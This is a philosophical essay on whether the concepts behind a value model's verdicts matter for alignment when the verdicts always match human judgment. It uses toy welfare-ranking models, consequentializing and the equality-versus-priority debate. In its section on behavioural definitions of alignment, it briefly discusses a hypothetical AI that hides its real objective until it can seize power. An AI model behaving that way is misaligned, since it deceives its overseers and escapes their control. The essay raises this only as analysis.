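# Whether the concepts behind a value model's verdicts matter for alignment when its verdicts are right in every case

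## What it means for two value models to agree on every case

A value model is an AI system, or part of one, that takes a description of a choice and returns a verdict on the options or a score for each. A familiar kind is the reward model, which developers train on people's preferences between pairs of answers. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people would want them to, relies heavily on value models. Researchers mostly judge these models by how often their verdicts match people's.

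Suppose that in every case, a value model gives the verdict humans would give, but reaches it through different concepts. The deflationary view holds that a difference no input can reveal doesn't matter for alignment. Its opponents hold that the concepts still matter, because people want decisions explained to them, want a system to respond to moral argument and to correction by stated reasons, and want its concepts to combine properly with other concepts.

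Most worries about machine concepts concern models whose odd concepts also lead to wrong verdicts. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can align their values. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. A picture of a wolf on grass would expose the mistake, so ordinary testing could in principle catch it. Two value models that agree on every case present a harder problem, closer to another example in the paper, from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "temporal stage of a rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and Quine argued that all of these fit any evidence the linguist could gather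 from the speaker's behaviour.

### Extension, intension and finer differences

The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to. Two concepts are coextensive when they apply to exactly the same things, and this can happen by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* takes the example of "human" and "featherless biped" from the logician Rudolf Carnap. The two concepts apply to the same beings in our world, but we can easily imagine a world with nonhuman featherless bipeds.

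Triangles give a tighter case. An equilateral triangle has three equal sides, and an equiangular triangle has three equal angles. Euclid proved that equal sides of a triangle lie opposite equal angles, and the converse, so any possible triangle with one feature has the other. The two concepts are therefore necessarily coextensive, but they still seem to be different concepts. A carpenter tests for one with a ruler and for the other with a protractor, and someone can know that a triangle has equal sides before learning anything about its angles. The match doesn't extend to four-sided figures, since a rhombus has four equal sides but usually not four equal angles.

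Possible-worlds semantics, a family of methods that logicians developed in the mid-twentieth century, makes the contrast between the biped and the triangle exact. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. As Perry explains in *Semantics, Possible-Worlds*, the theory models a property as a function, called an intension, that takes each world to the property's extension, the set of things that have the property in that world. If A(w) is the extension of concept A in world w, then concepts A and B are coextensive in the actual world when A(w) = B(w) for that world, and they share an intension when A(w) = B(w) for every world. "Human" and "featherless biped" are coextensive in the actual world but have different intensions. "Equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" have the same extension in every world, so they have the same intension in this theory.

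The same analysis applies to value models. A value model's verdicts on pairs of options determine the set of ordered pairs in which it ranks the first option above the second. If two models give the same verdict on every possible choice, they determine the same set in every world and therefore share an intension. Any remaining difference between them is too fine-grained for intensions to capture.

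Philosophers call such differences hyperintensional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021), a concept is hyperintensional if it distinguishes between necessarily equivalent contents. Max Cresswell introduced the word in 1975 for places in a sentence where swapping one logical equivalent for another can change whether the sentence is true. Philosophers have since widened it to cover every kind of strict necessity. The clause after "because" is probably such a place. "The builder could cut all the beams to one length because the frame was an equilateral triangle" is a satisfactory explanation. If "equiangular" replaces "equilateral", the explanation becomes puzzling, or at least is missing a step, even though a triangle is equiangular exactly when it is equilateral.

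People debating value models often use the older word, "intensional", for the difference between two models that sort cases the same way but by different concepts or reasons. This looser usage has precedent. Perry notes that some writers use "intensional" for anything not extensional while others give it a narrower sense, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the two triangle concepts as an example in its entry on intensional logic. But the usage can mislead, because someone who hears that two models "differ in intension" could reasonably conclude that they disagree on some possible case, when here they agree on every one.

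Not everyone accepts that hyperintensional differences are differences in the world. Some philosophers think that being an equilateral triangle and being an equiangular triangle are two properties. Jackson and Pettit (1995), in *Comments On Van Roojen*, reply that the arguments for this view concern something closer to concepts and don't affect properties understood as ways things might be. *Hyperintensionality*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, similarly separates the claim about reality that facts which necessarily obtain together are the same fact from a claim about language. A person could accept the claim about reality and still think that two sentences reporting the same fact differ in meaning.

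Timothy Williamson is more sceptical still. He argues that the intuitions behind hyperintensional theories come from rough mental shortcuts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his evidence is that people have the same intuitions even where there is no difference in meaning. "Vera is a vixen because Vera is a female fox" sounds right to most people, and the reverse sounds wrong, even though "vixen" and "female fox" are synonyms. Similarly, two descriptions of value models can sound like different moral outlooks when they are two wordings of the same one. Williamson's critics dispute both the psychology and the conclusion, but we can ask the question about alignment without settling this dispute. A value model is, among other things, a procedure, and procedures can differ whether or not they detect the same property, as using a ruler differs from using a protractor.

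### Two models that rank every distribution alike

Two invented value models, whose workings are fully known, can illustrate agreement on every case. Both rank ways of dividing welfare between two people. The distribution (x, y) gives x units to one person and y units to the other. The example assumes that the units are comparable, so one person's amount can be added to or subtracted from the other's.

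The worst-off model scores a distribution by what the worse-off person gets:

min(x, y)

The total-minus-gap model scores it by total welfare, less the gap between the two people:

(x + y) − |x − y|

These look like different moral outlooks. A defender of the worst-off model would talk about the claims of whoever has least. A defender of the total-minus-gap model would talk about making people better off overall while holding inequality down, and need never mention the worse-off person. Yet the two scores are locked together. Suppose first that x is at least as large as y. Then |x − y| is x − y, and the total-minus-gap score is

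(x + y) − (x − y) = 2y.

The worse-off person gets y, so this is twice the worst-off score. If instead y is larger, |x − y| is y − x, and the score is

(x + y) − (y − x) = 2x,

which is again twice what the worse-off person gets. No other possibility exists, so for all real numbers x and y,

(x + y) − |x − y| = 2 min(x, y).

Doubling every score in a list never changes the order and never makes or breaks a tie. The two models therefore rank any distributions the same way, including ones with fractions and negative numbers.

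| Distribution | Worst-off score | Total | Gap | Total-minus-gap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 6) | 6 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| (20, 5) | 5 | 25 | 15 | 10 |

The worst-off model ranks (9, 6) above (5, 5) by 6 to 5, and the total-minus-gap model does so by 12 to 10. Both models rank (20, 5) and (5, 5) equally, even though (20, 5) contains two and a half times as much welfare. In the total-minus-gap model, each extra unit for the better-off person adds one to both the total and the gap, so subtracting the gap cancels the gain.

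The two models compute different quantities to reach their verdicts. The worst-off model compares two numbers and discards the larger, without computing the total or the gap. The total-minus-gap model computes both and never singles out either person. The models therefore differ in what Franz Dietrich and Christian List call a reasons structure, an account of which properties matter in a choice and how they weigh against each other. Anyone who has followed the proof can move freely between the formulas, which counts in favour of saying they express only one concept, as "vixen" and "female fox" do. But the difference in reasons structure is enough for an intensional difference in the sense the debate needs, though it leaves open whether that difference is important.

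*Accounting for Context* (2026) criticizes research on value alignment because it tends to represent ethical theories "thinly", as utility functions or preference orderings, and so leaves out how and why a theory supports its evaluations. If a moral theory is only an ordering of options, the table above describes one theory with two scoring scales. A deflationist can accept that description and question whether it loses anything.

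### How much "every case" covers

The example models agree because of algebra, which holds in every possible world. Other pairs of models might agree across a narrower range, so it matters what "possible" means in "every possible case". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* distinguishes several strengths of necessity. A truth can hold by logic alone, by the meanings of the words ("all bachelors are unmarried"), by the nature of the thing (gold has 79 protons in each atom), or by the laws of physics. More controversially, some philosophers add truths that hold by fundamental moral law. For example, a model that scores vehicles by their speed agrees with one that scores them by their speed or the speed of light, whichever is less, in any world with our physics. The two could disagree in a world where vehicles can travel faster than light. An engineer has no reason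 to care about that possibility, but it matters to a philosopher who wants agreement in every conceivable case.

The same encyclopedia entry points out that saying that two sets of properties always vary together describes a pattern without explaining it. This point applies well beyond ethics. Perfect agreement between a value model and human judgment would also be a pattern, with many possible explanations.

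A value model takes a *described* choice, and people's judgments can also depend on the description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a job applicant who hears either that she has a 40% chance of succeeding or that she has a 60% chance of failing. The two statements are necessarily equivalent, but people who hear the version about success are more prone to believe in a good outcome. If "every case" means every description, a model that matched human verdicts would have to reproduce such shifts. If it means every situation, someone first has to decide which of the conflicting human verdicts the model should match. This problem does not arise with (x, y), because each distribution has one standard notation, but ordinary language allows many descriptions of the same situation.

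No finite set of tests can establish that two value models agree on every case. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that even very simple networks can fit the same data equally well and still differ freely on inputs outside the data. We therefore assume the agreement in order to ask whether the concepts behind the verdicts would still matter for alignment.

### Three strengths of agreement

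In that assumption, "the models agree" can mean at least three things. Verdict agreement means that two models give the same verdict on every possible choice. Full-input agreement means that they give the same output to every input, including questions, arguments and requests for reasons as well as choices. Agreement under change means that they would still agree after any training, editing or extension applied to both. Each kind of agreement implies the one before it but not the one after it. Full-input agreement implies verdict agreement because choices are among the inputs, and agreement under change implies full-input agreement because the possible changes include making no change at all.

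The example models have verdict agreement, which covers only which option wins. They would lack full-input agreement if each had a text interface that reports the calculation behind a verdict. If a user asked why (9, 6) beat (5, 5), the worst-off model would report that the worse-off person gets 6 instead of 5, while the total-minus-gap model would report that the total rises by 5 and the gap by only 3. Even if the user asked only for the scores, the outputs would differ, because the worst-off model gives the two options 6 and 5 and the total-minus-gap model gives them 12 and 10.

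Something similar, though much less tidy, happens in existing systems. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts and reasons from human annotators and language models on 500 short moral scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority verdict on between 88% and 89% of them. For the everyday scenarios, humans and models that judged an action wrong also chose the principles it violated from a list of ten, such as harm, truthfulness and respect. Overlap was the share of the principles chosen by either party that both had chosen. It averaged 0.35 between models and humans, with some smaller open models included. Between one human and another it was only slightly higher, at 0.42, so a good part of the mismatch is the ordinary variety of human reasons. The three leading models had an overlap of 0.69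 among themselves, so their stated reasons resembled one another's far more than they resembled people's, or than people's resembled each other's.

This is evidence that verdicts can match in practice when reasons don't, but it is only partial, because the models disagreed with the majority verdict in more than one case in ten. It also concerns only stated reasons. Machidon and colleagues do not treat the reasons a model gives as a record of what produced its verdict, and a model could learn to recite human reasons while its internal workings stayed the same. Two systems that recited the same reasons for everything and answered every follow-up question alike would have full-input agreement even if their internal workings differed.

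Two networks can agree on every input and still disagree after the same change is made to both. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then multiplies the result by a second. It computes 6x whether the weights are 3 and 2 or 6 and 1, so no input can distinguish the two versions. If 1 is added to the first weight in each, the first version computes 8x and the second computes 7x.

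Braun and colleagues worked out the general theory for networks of this type, where the weights are matrices and infinitely many settings produce the same outputs. They also calculated how much error random noise in the weights causes. In the miniature version, if independent noise of variance s² disturbs each weight, the expected squared error on an input of 1 is (3² + 2²)s² + s⁴ for weights of 3 and 2, and (6² + 1²)s² + s⁴ for weights of 6 and 1. When the noise is small, these are about 13s² and 37s², so the same noise causes nearly three times as much error in the second setting. The group then trained larger, nonlinear networks to recognise handwritten digits and altered them in ways that provably left every output unchanged, for instance by adding units that fed into nothing or by rescaling units and compensating downstream. Under noise in the weights, the altered networks lost accuracy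 faster than the originals. Noise is a crude stand-in for retraining, which pushes weights in a chosen direction, but the result shows that systems with identical outputs can respond differently to a change in their weights.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour, so a single picture shows a network's output for every input it can receive. One network, which came out of an open-ended evolutionary search, draws a skull. The researchers used standard training methods to make another network draw the same skull. The evolved network had largely separate components for separate features of the image, while the trained one built the skull from redundant, entangled fragments. When the researchers varied individual weights, networks like the evolved one gave much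 more coherent variations on the picture. The researchers present these toy networks as an analogy for large language models, not as a measurement of one.

Philosophers of language faced the same problem decades earlier. Gareth Evans described a miniature language of a hundred sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. A theory that lists the meaning of each sentence separately gives the same results as a theory that assigns a meaning to each name and predicate and combines them. Evans thought there could still be a fact about which theory a speaker embodied. A speaker who combines meanings and forgets a name should lose all ten sentences containing it, whereas a speaker with a hundred separate entries might lose any one sentence alone. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, describes the resulting position, that the form of a good theory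 has to reflect the causal structure of the states underlying the speaker's dispositions. What a speaker would do after learning or forgetting something is evidence about that structure.

Whether two models agree under the same change depends on what counts as "the same change." *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) mentions the simplest way for two networks to differ inside but behave alike, which is to shuffle the hidden units along with their connections. Ordinary training applies the same rule to every unit, so a network and its shuffled copy should continue to behave alike if they are trained on the same examples in the same order. But deleting the third unit removes a different unit from each network and may well make them behave differently. If every edit counts, including those that identify parts by position, almost no two systems agree under change unless they are copies of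 each other, and a failure to agree reveals very little about their concepts. The more interesting changes are those people can specify without referring to the wiring, such as new training examples, a correction in words, or the addition of a third person to a model that has only ever compared two.

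## The case that a difference no input reveals does not matter

The deflationary view comes from pragmatism, a philosophical movement that began in the United States in the 1870s. In 1878 its founder, Charles Sanders Peirce, published a rule for making ideas clear, which philosophers now call the pragmatic maxim. Under this rule, our whole idea of an object is our idea of the effects we think it has that could conceivably matter in practice. To call a stone hard, for example, is to expect that most other substances won't scratch it.

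William James popularised the maxim in lectures he published in 1907, with a story about a camping party and a squirrel. A man walks round a tree to get a look at a squirrel clinging to the trunk, but the squirrel moves round just as fast, belly towards him, keeping the tree between them. The campers argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if that means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing at its side and behind it. Once the campers know both of these facts, they have nothing left to argue about. James advised asking what difference it would make to anyone if one side of a dispute were right, and dropping the dispute if the answer is none.

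A deflationist asks the same question about the worst-off model, which ranks distributions by what the worse-off person gets, and the total-minus-gap model, which ranks them by total welfare minus the gap. If a charity uses one of these models to decide between ways of helping two people, the same people get the same help whichever model it uses.

Peirce changed his mind about how far the maxim reaches. He imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of cotton and burns up before anything has pressed on it. In 1878 he thought that whether to call it hard was only a matter of how we arrange our language. By 1905 he thought this was a mistake, because there is a fact about what *would* have happened if someone had tried to scratch the diamond. The deflationary view follows the later Peirce. It applies only to differences that no possible input could reveal, so a difference that would show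 up only on an input nobody ever sends still counts.

Peirce's pragmatic maxim doesn't settle the question by itself, because the "effects" it refers to include more than verdicts. A carpenter with a ruler but no protractor can check that a triangle is equilateral more easily than that it is equiangular, which is a practical difference between the two concepts. A pragmatist can therefore agree that a difference with no effects doesn't matter and still deny that inputs and outputs reveal all the effects.

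### Jackson's argument that there is only one property

Frank Jackson's argument about what moral words pick out in the world, in his 1998 book *From Metaphysics to Ethics*, starts from the claim that the ethical supervenes on the descriptive, meaning there can be no ethical difference without a descriptive one. Jackson and Pettit apply this to whole worlds, so that any two possible worlds that are exactly alike descriptively are exactly alike ethically. Descriptive facts are those that people can state without moral or evaluative words, including facts about everyone's feelings and attitudes. If a lie was wrong in one world, it can't have been fine in another world that matched the first in every word, motive and consequence.

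Suikkanen, in *Non-Naturalism*, sets out the rest of the argument for the property of being right. Each possible right act has a complete description (D1, D2, D3 and so on) that includes every descriptive fact about it, including how it relates to everything else in its world. Joining all these descriptions with "or" gives an enormous predicate, "is D1 or D2 or D3 ...", that contains no moral words. Every right act satisfies this predicate because its own description is on the list. No other act does, because an act that fitted D1 without being right would differ ethically from the right act that D1 describes without differing descriptively. "Right" and the long predicate are therefore necessarily coextensive. Jackson adds the premise that necessarily coextensive predicates pick out a single property, and concludes that rightness is a descriptive property.

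Allan Gibbard gives a similar argument about a person with a *hyperplan*, a plan for what to do in every possible situation. For this person, being what one ought to do amounts to being act A1 in circumstances C1, or act A2 in circumstances C2, and so on. A value model that gives a verdict on every possible choice determines something very like a hyperplan, and two models whose verdicts always agree determine the same one. If Jackson and Gibbard are right about properties, the two models detect the same property, so neither tracks anything in the world that the other misses.

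Many critics reject the premise that predicates pick out one property if they apply to the same things in every possible world. The standard counterexample is equilateral and equiangular triangles, and Suikkanen lists others, such as being the only even prime number and being the positive square root of 4. Jackson and Pettit reply that the triangle example bears on concepts, not properties, and this reply would also cover Suikkanen's examples. Jackson and Pettit add that few people think water and H2O are distinct kinds, even though it took investigation to find out that all water is H2O. Jackson and Bart Streumer, who defends a broader version of the argument, also worry that there would be absurdly many properties, since we could in principle construct uncountably many predicates that apply to the same things in every world, and each would have its own property. Their opponents answer that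 only some of these predicates pick out separate properties. Suikkanen thinks this exchange of intuitions ends in a stalemate.

Even if Jackson and Pettit's reply succeeds, it supports deflationism about value models less than it seems to. They defend the claim that there is one property by allowing that there may be two concepts. This leaves open the question in dispute about value models, which is whether the difference between two concepts can matter when both pick out the same property.

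Jackson was also cautious about the premise. Stratton-Lake (2018), in *Necessarily co-extensive predicates and reduction*, quotes him calling necessary coextension a reason for identifying properties that is "strong but not apodictic", or short of proof. Streumer, who is bolder, argues both that moral properties would have to be descriptive and that they couldn't be, and concludes that there aren't any, so nothing is right or wrong. Stratton-Lake thinks that anyone who has to choose should give up the premise rather than the belief that rape is wrong.

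Stratton-Lake also has an objection for those who keep the premise. When we learn that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" name the same planet, we learn that there is one planet instead of two, but not what sort of planet it is. Similarly, if we learn that "right" and the long predicate pick out the same property, we don't thereby learn that the property is descriptive. He argues that it would be descriptive only if all right acts resembled one another in some descriptive way. This is a serious problem for Jackson, but a deflationist can accept it, because the deflationary view requires only that there is one property, whatever its nature.

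Timothy Williamson distrusts hyperintensional intuitions, but in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences* (2001) he objects to an earlier step in Jackson's argument. He argues that the supervenience claim Jackson cites is too weak to establish coextension. Supervenience for whole worlds allows a world with two descriptively identical halves, one containing a right act and the other a wrong act, provided that every other world with the same description also contains one right act and one wrong one. The two acts fit the same complete description, so no descriptive predicate could apply to the right one alone. To exclude such a world, Jackson needs the principle that any two acts alike in every descriptive respect are alike ethically. Williamson accepts that coextension follows from stronger supervenience claims, but considers them more dubious than the one Jackson cites.

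Williamson's doubt is much less serious for value models. A model that always gives the same output for the same input automatically satisfies the stronger principle, because its only input is the description of the choice.

In *Red, Bitter, Best*, Yablo asks how much Jackson's conclusion would achieve even if it were true. Even if the word "reasonable" does mark some descriptive line between actions, people could disagree just as much as before about which side a particular action falls on. The long predicate wouldn't help them, since writing it down requires knowing which acts are right.

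### Rewriting a moral theory as a ranking of outcomes

James Dreier makes the deflationary claim about moral theories. A consequentialist theory permits an act when no available alternative has a better outcome. Other theories seem to work differently, for instance by banning certain kinds of act whatever the outcome. Dreier's *Extensional Equivalence Thesis* is that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that matches its verdict on every act. Philosophers call constructing such a counterpart "consequentializing".

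A consequentialist theory can reproduce the verdicts of an absolute ban on lying. Suppose Ann can stop two colleagues from lying by telling one lie herself. The ban forbids her to do it. Just counting lies as bad doesn't reproduce this verdict, because two lies are worse than one, and Ann would then have to lie. The solution is to include Ann's own act in the outcome and to give each person a separate ranking of outcomes. As Schroeder explains in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, each agent then assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. In Ann's ranking, every outcome in which she lies comes below every outcome in which she doesn't, no matter how many lies other people tell. If she brings about the outcome that ranks highest for her, she obeys the ban.

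The rankings also have to vary with time. If one lie today would prevent Ann from telling five next week, an absolute ban still forbids today's lie, so today Ann must rank that lie as worse than next week's five combined. Schroeder notes that people could reasonably find such a theory of value hard to believe, since it assigns hugely different values to lies that are otherwise alike.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* calls the general recipe for this the Footian Procedure, after the philosopher Philippa Foot. For every choice, the procedure ranks the outcomes of the acts that the original theory permits above the outcomes of the acts it forbids. A counterpart that uses this ranking always gives the same verdicts as the original. Counterparts can be built in other directions too. One interpretation of Kant's ethics is that an act is right when it shows proper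 respect for humanity. If we add the assumption that an act shows proper respect exactly when it maximises pleasure minus pain, we get a Kantian theory with all the verdicts of utilitarianism.

The procedure has limits. Campbell Brown points out that a moral theory might rate act A above act B, B above C, and C above A. If a ranking of outcomes can't be circular, no consequentialist counterpart can match this theory. A value model that gives each option a single fixed score couldn't match it either, since numerical order can't be circular. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that even Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics can't be converted this way if the result has to be a substantive version of consequentialism as well as give the right verdicts.

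If the procedure works, Dreier sees little at stake between a theory and its counterpart, because he thinks only a moral view's extension matters. His *Extensionality Thesis* reduces a moral theory to its deontic content, its verdicts on which options are permissible in each context. On this view, a follower of the ban on lying and a follower of its consequentialist counterpart disagree no more than two people who give the boiling point of water, one as 100 degrees Celsius and the other as 212 degrees Fahrenheit.

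Dreier's example is equality. John Rawls insisted that equality doesn't make an outcome good but does help make the act that produces the outcome right. Someone else might hold that equality is a good feature of outcomes and helps make acts right for that reason. Dreier thinks these two people would soon realise they disagreed only about notation, since equality plays the same role in both theories.

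This rests on an idea that Dreier takes from Foot, who suggested that moral theories create the notion of a good state of affairs. If so, people can't know which states of affairs are good before they have a moral theory, and then ask whether morality tells us to produce as many of them as possible. Dreier adds that our notion of a good outcome, such as it is, is too thin to separate from the notion of what we are to choose. If "best outcome" means little more than "outcome to choose", any theory about what to choose is already a theory about the best outcome.

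Schroeder's objection uses a theory, described by Robert Nozick, that requires us to maximise the total happiness of all living beings but forbids us to use or sacrifice human beings for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can outweigh another's loss, whereas the restriction only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone who holds this theory has a good reason to reserve the word "good" for happiness and to treat the restriction as something else. Goodness would then be one of the things that determine what we should choose. Dreier describes his own view of goodness as a suspicion and a hunch, and Schroeder seems right that it doesn't amount to an argument against Nozick's separation of happiness from the restriction.

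A deflationist can reply that Nozick's division makes no difference to which acts the theory permits. Schroeder has shown that the two versions differ in structure, but not that they would ever lead anyone to act differently. Whether this matters depends on what a moral theory is for. Douglas Portmore thinks a theory should also explain its verdicts, since a utilitarian and a Kantian could agree about which acts are permissible and still disagree about what makes them so.

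Portmore also consequentializes theories, but his reason conflicts with Dreier's. He thinks the consequentialist version of a theory can be more plausible than the original. As Schroeder observes, that makes sense only if the two versions are different theories, since a theory can't be more plausible than itself.

Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, accepts that the equivalence runs both ways, so we could equally well rewrite consequentialist theories as non-consequentialist ones. He doesn't conclude that every moral disagreement is about notation. He argues that the more important contrast is between theories that give everyone the same aims and theories that give each agent different ones, and this contrast does affect verdicts. If everyone shares the aim of reducing the number of lies, Ann should lie to stop her colleagues from lying, but if each person aims not to lie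 herself, Ann shouldn't.

Some philosophers consequentialize for convenience. Seth Lazar does it to use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to work out what his non-consequentialist theory implies about risky choices. Colyvan, Cox and Steele, who use a similar method, concede that their models misrepresent or obscure the justifications that a follower of the original theory would give. A developer who trains a value model on verdicts alone is in much the same position.

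### Equality and priority

Philosophers disagree about whether two theories of how welfare should be distributed, egalitarianism and prioritarianism, can share a ranking. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Equality Versus Priority*, traces part of the dispute to papers that the World Health Organization commissioned in 2000. Egalitarians think it is bad in itself, when and because it is unfair, for some people to be worse off than others. Prioritarians think that a gain in welfare matters more the less welfare a person has, regardless of how anyone else is doing. If only one person existed, an egalitarian would have no inequality to object to, but a prioritarian would still think that a gain mattered more if that person was badly off.

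Fleurbaey (2015), in *Equality Versus Priority*, argues that we should separate the reasons for a preference between distributions from the content of the preference. According to Voorhoeve, he claims that an egalitarian ranking that cares about both average welfare and inequality can always reproduce a prioritarian's ranking. A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose that a prioritarian scores a distribution (x, y), where neither number is negative, as

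√x + √y.

The square root makes each extra unit count for less as a person's welfare rises. Now suppose that an egalitarian starts with average welfare and subtracts a penalty for inequality:

(x + y)/2 − (√x − √y)²/4.

The penalty is zero when x and y are equal and positive otherwise. Multiplying out the square turns the egalitarian's score into (√x + √y)²/4, a quarter of the square of the prioritarian's score. Squaring non-negative numbers and dividing by four preserves their order, so the two scores always rank distributions alike. For instance, the prioritarian gives both (9, 1) and (4, 4) a score of 4. The egalitarian does too, since (9, 1) has an average of 5 and a penalty of 1, while (4, 4) has an average of 4 and no penalty.

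Enflo (2022), in *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism*, agrees with Fleurbaey and offers six arguments for the general claim that the two theories can use the same measures of social welfare. One argument compares the theories' minimal requirements. A prioritarian measure must rank giving a fixed benefit to the worse-off of two people above giving it to the better-off. An egalitarian measure must rank the more equal of two distributions higher when they are otherwise alike. If two people have 6 and 4 units, an extra unit for the worse-off one produces (6, 5), and an extra unit for the better-off one produces (7, 4). The total is 11 either way, and (6, 5) is more equal, so both measures must rank it higher.

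Broome (2015), in a reply also titled *Equality Versus Priority*, describes a choice on which he thinks the theories must differ. In Voorhoeve's version, the choice is between two prospects for Ann and Bob. Under G, they both get 1 or they both get 2, with equal probability. Under H, one gets 1 and the other gets 2, and each is equally likely to get 2. Each person's chances are the same under both prospects. Broome argues that a prioritarian, who values each person's situation separately, must therefore be indifferent. An egalitarian who cares about equal outcomes should prefer G, because only G guarantees them.

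The two formulas above disagree here if each theorist takes the average of the scores for the possible outcomes. The prioritarian gets 1 + √2, or about 2.41, for both prospects, while the egalitarian gets 1.5 for G and about 1.46 for H. This can happen even though the formulas agree about every pair of certain distributions, because squaring preserves the order of scores but not always the order of their averages. The worst-off and total-minus-gap models both prefer G. The worst-off model averages 1.5 for G and 1 for H, and the total-minus-gap model averages 3 and 2. The second model's scores are always double the first's, so its averages are too.

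Fleurbaey replies that Broome's way of separating the theories relies on controversial assumptions about how to evaluate risky prospects for a group. In the example, an egalitarian who took the square root of each outcome's score before averaging would be indifferent between G and H, like the prioritarian. So whether the two theories agree in every case depends on whether gambles count as cases and how each theory evaluates them.

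As a deflationist would expect, both sides of this debate assume that the practical importance of the distinction depends on whether any choice separates the theories, and they look for one. But Fleurbaey and Enflo don't conclude that there is only one theory. Fleurbaey allows that an egalitarian and a prioritarian may share preferences for different reasons. Enflo thinks that a social welfare theory is meant to explain as well as evaluate, and that a formula isn't a complete theory because it doesn't state clearly what social welfare depends on.

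### Alignment defined by behaviour

Definitions of AI alignment divide along similar lines. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish several meanings researchers give the word. Some consider a system aligned if it does what we want, and they try to align behaviour they can measure. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions, called models misaligned because their outputs could be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. Researchers who worry about AI systems taking control from people focus instead on what a system is optimising for. They fear that a capable system could hide its real objective until nobody could stop it.

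A hidden objective of this kind isn't a counterexample to the deflationary view. A system that behaves well until it can seize power will behave badly on inputs that give it the opportunity. Those inputs exist even if developers never find them in testing, so the system doesn't agree with a trustworthy one on every input.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) calls a system *practically* aligned with respect to power-seeking if it doesn't seek power in misaligned ways on any input it will in fact receive, and *fully* aligned if it wouldn't do so on any physically possible input. Only full alignment, then, is a claim about every case. The difference between the two resembles the difference between Peirce's early and late views of the untouched diamond.

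Neither definition is purely behavioural, however. Carlsmith counts behaviour as misaligned only if it is unintended and results from a problem with the system's objectives. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly defines misalignment as producing outputs that cause harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers wouldn't endorse. Intrinsic reasons are, roughly, factors that the system could in principle have predicted. If an AI system recommends a bridge design that fails because of a fault in the ground it couldn't have known about, the harm is a mistake, but it is misalignment if the system foresaw the collapse and recommended the design anyway.

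Both definitions refer to something behind the outputs, but they do so to classify bad behaviour by its cause. So a value model that always gave the right verdict and did no other harm would not be misaligned under either definition, whatever concepts it used. This is some support for the deflationary view, though it shows only how people have chosen to define a word, and both definitions were written with harm in mind.

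Some people in AI safety think that alignment depends on more than a system's inputs and outputs. They imagine a system that regularly forms plans to hurt someone and has a separate component that cancels every plan. Its outputs are perfect, but many people would hesitate to call it aligned. One reply is that a good system may need to think through terrible options in order to reject them, as a chess player thinks through moves that would lose the queen. Another is that researchers can't yet read a system's thoughts reliably, so they have to judge it by its behaviour. The second reply is about the evidence available to researchers, and doesn't establish that the hidden plans are harmless.

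Much of our unease about this system probably comes from imagining that the cancelling component fails. If it fails on some unusual input, the outputs weren't right in every case. If it could fail only after retraining or hardware damage, the worry is about a changed system. Any unease that remains once both possibilities are excluded looks more like distaste than a response to danger.

If a system suffered while computing its answers, or ran detailed simulations of people in agony, something bad would be happening inside it even if no output showed it. A deflationist should probably concede this exception and limit the view to what a system does to the people who deal with it.

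### A dilemma about fixed models

The deflationary case is a dilemma for anyone who thinks the concepts behind a value model's verdicts matter. They must say when it would matter whether a system used the worst-off model or the total-minus-gap model. If they describe an input that would get different outputs, such as a request for reasons, then the two systems didn't agree on every input, and the complaint is an ordinary one about outputs. If they admit that no input would get different outputs, then the difference couldn't make anyone who dealt with the system better or worse off.

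If two systems give the same output to every input, and the input includes the whole conversation so far, then a long conversation cannot reveal a difference between them any more than a single question can. Someone who opens with the same message gets the same reply from either system. They then have no reason to write anything different next, so both systems again receive the same input and give the same reply, and so on for every later turn. If the systems choose their replies partly at random, the same reasoning applies to the probability of each reply.

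How much the dilemma proves depends on the kind of agreement between the two models. If they have only verdict agreement, a deflationist can infer that they will always choose the same options, but not how they will answer questions. The deflationist needs full-input agreement to conclude that the difference between the models has no practical consequences.

It also requires each model to stay fixed and to affect the world only through its outputs. A fixed model always uses the same rule to turn inputs into outputs. It can keep track of a conversation, because the conversation is part of its input, but nobody retrains it, edits its weights or connects it to new components. For its outputs to be its only effect, nobody can inspect its internal workings to predict what it will do, or copy part of it into another system. Finally, the models must agree on every input, including those nobody has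 tested. A developer who knows only that two models matched on a million test cases can't use the dilemma to justify ignoring their concepts, because those concepts may be her best evidence about the cases she didn't test.

Real value models rarely stay fixed. A network that multiplies by 3 and then 2 and one that multiplies by 6 and then 1 satisfy the deflationist's conditions until someone adds 1 to the first weight of each, after which the first network multiplies its input by 8 and the second by 7. A developer who plans to retrain a model can therefore accept every step of the dilemma and still have a practical reason to care which concepts the model uses now.

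## The case that the concepts behind the verdicts still matter

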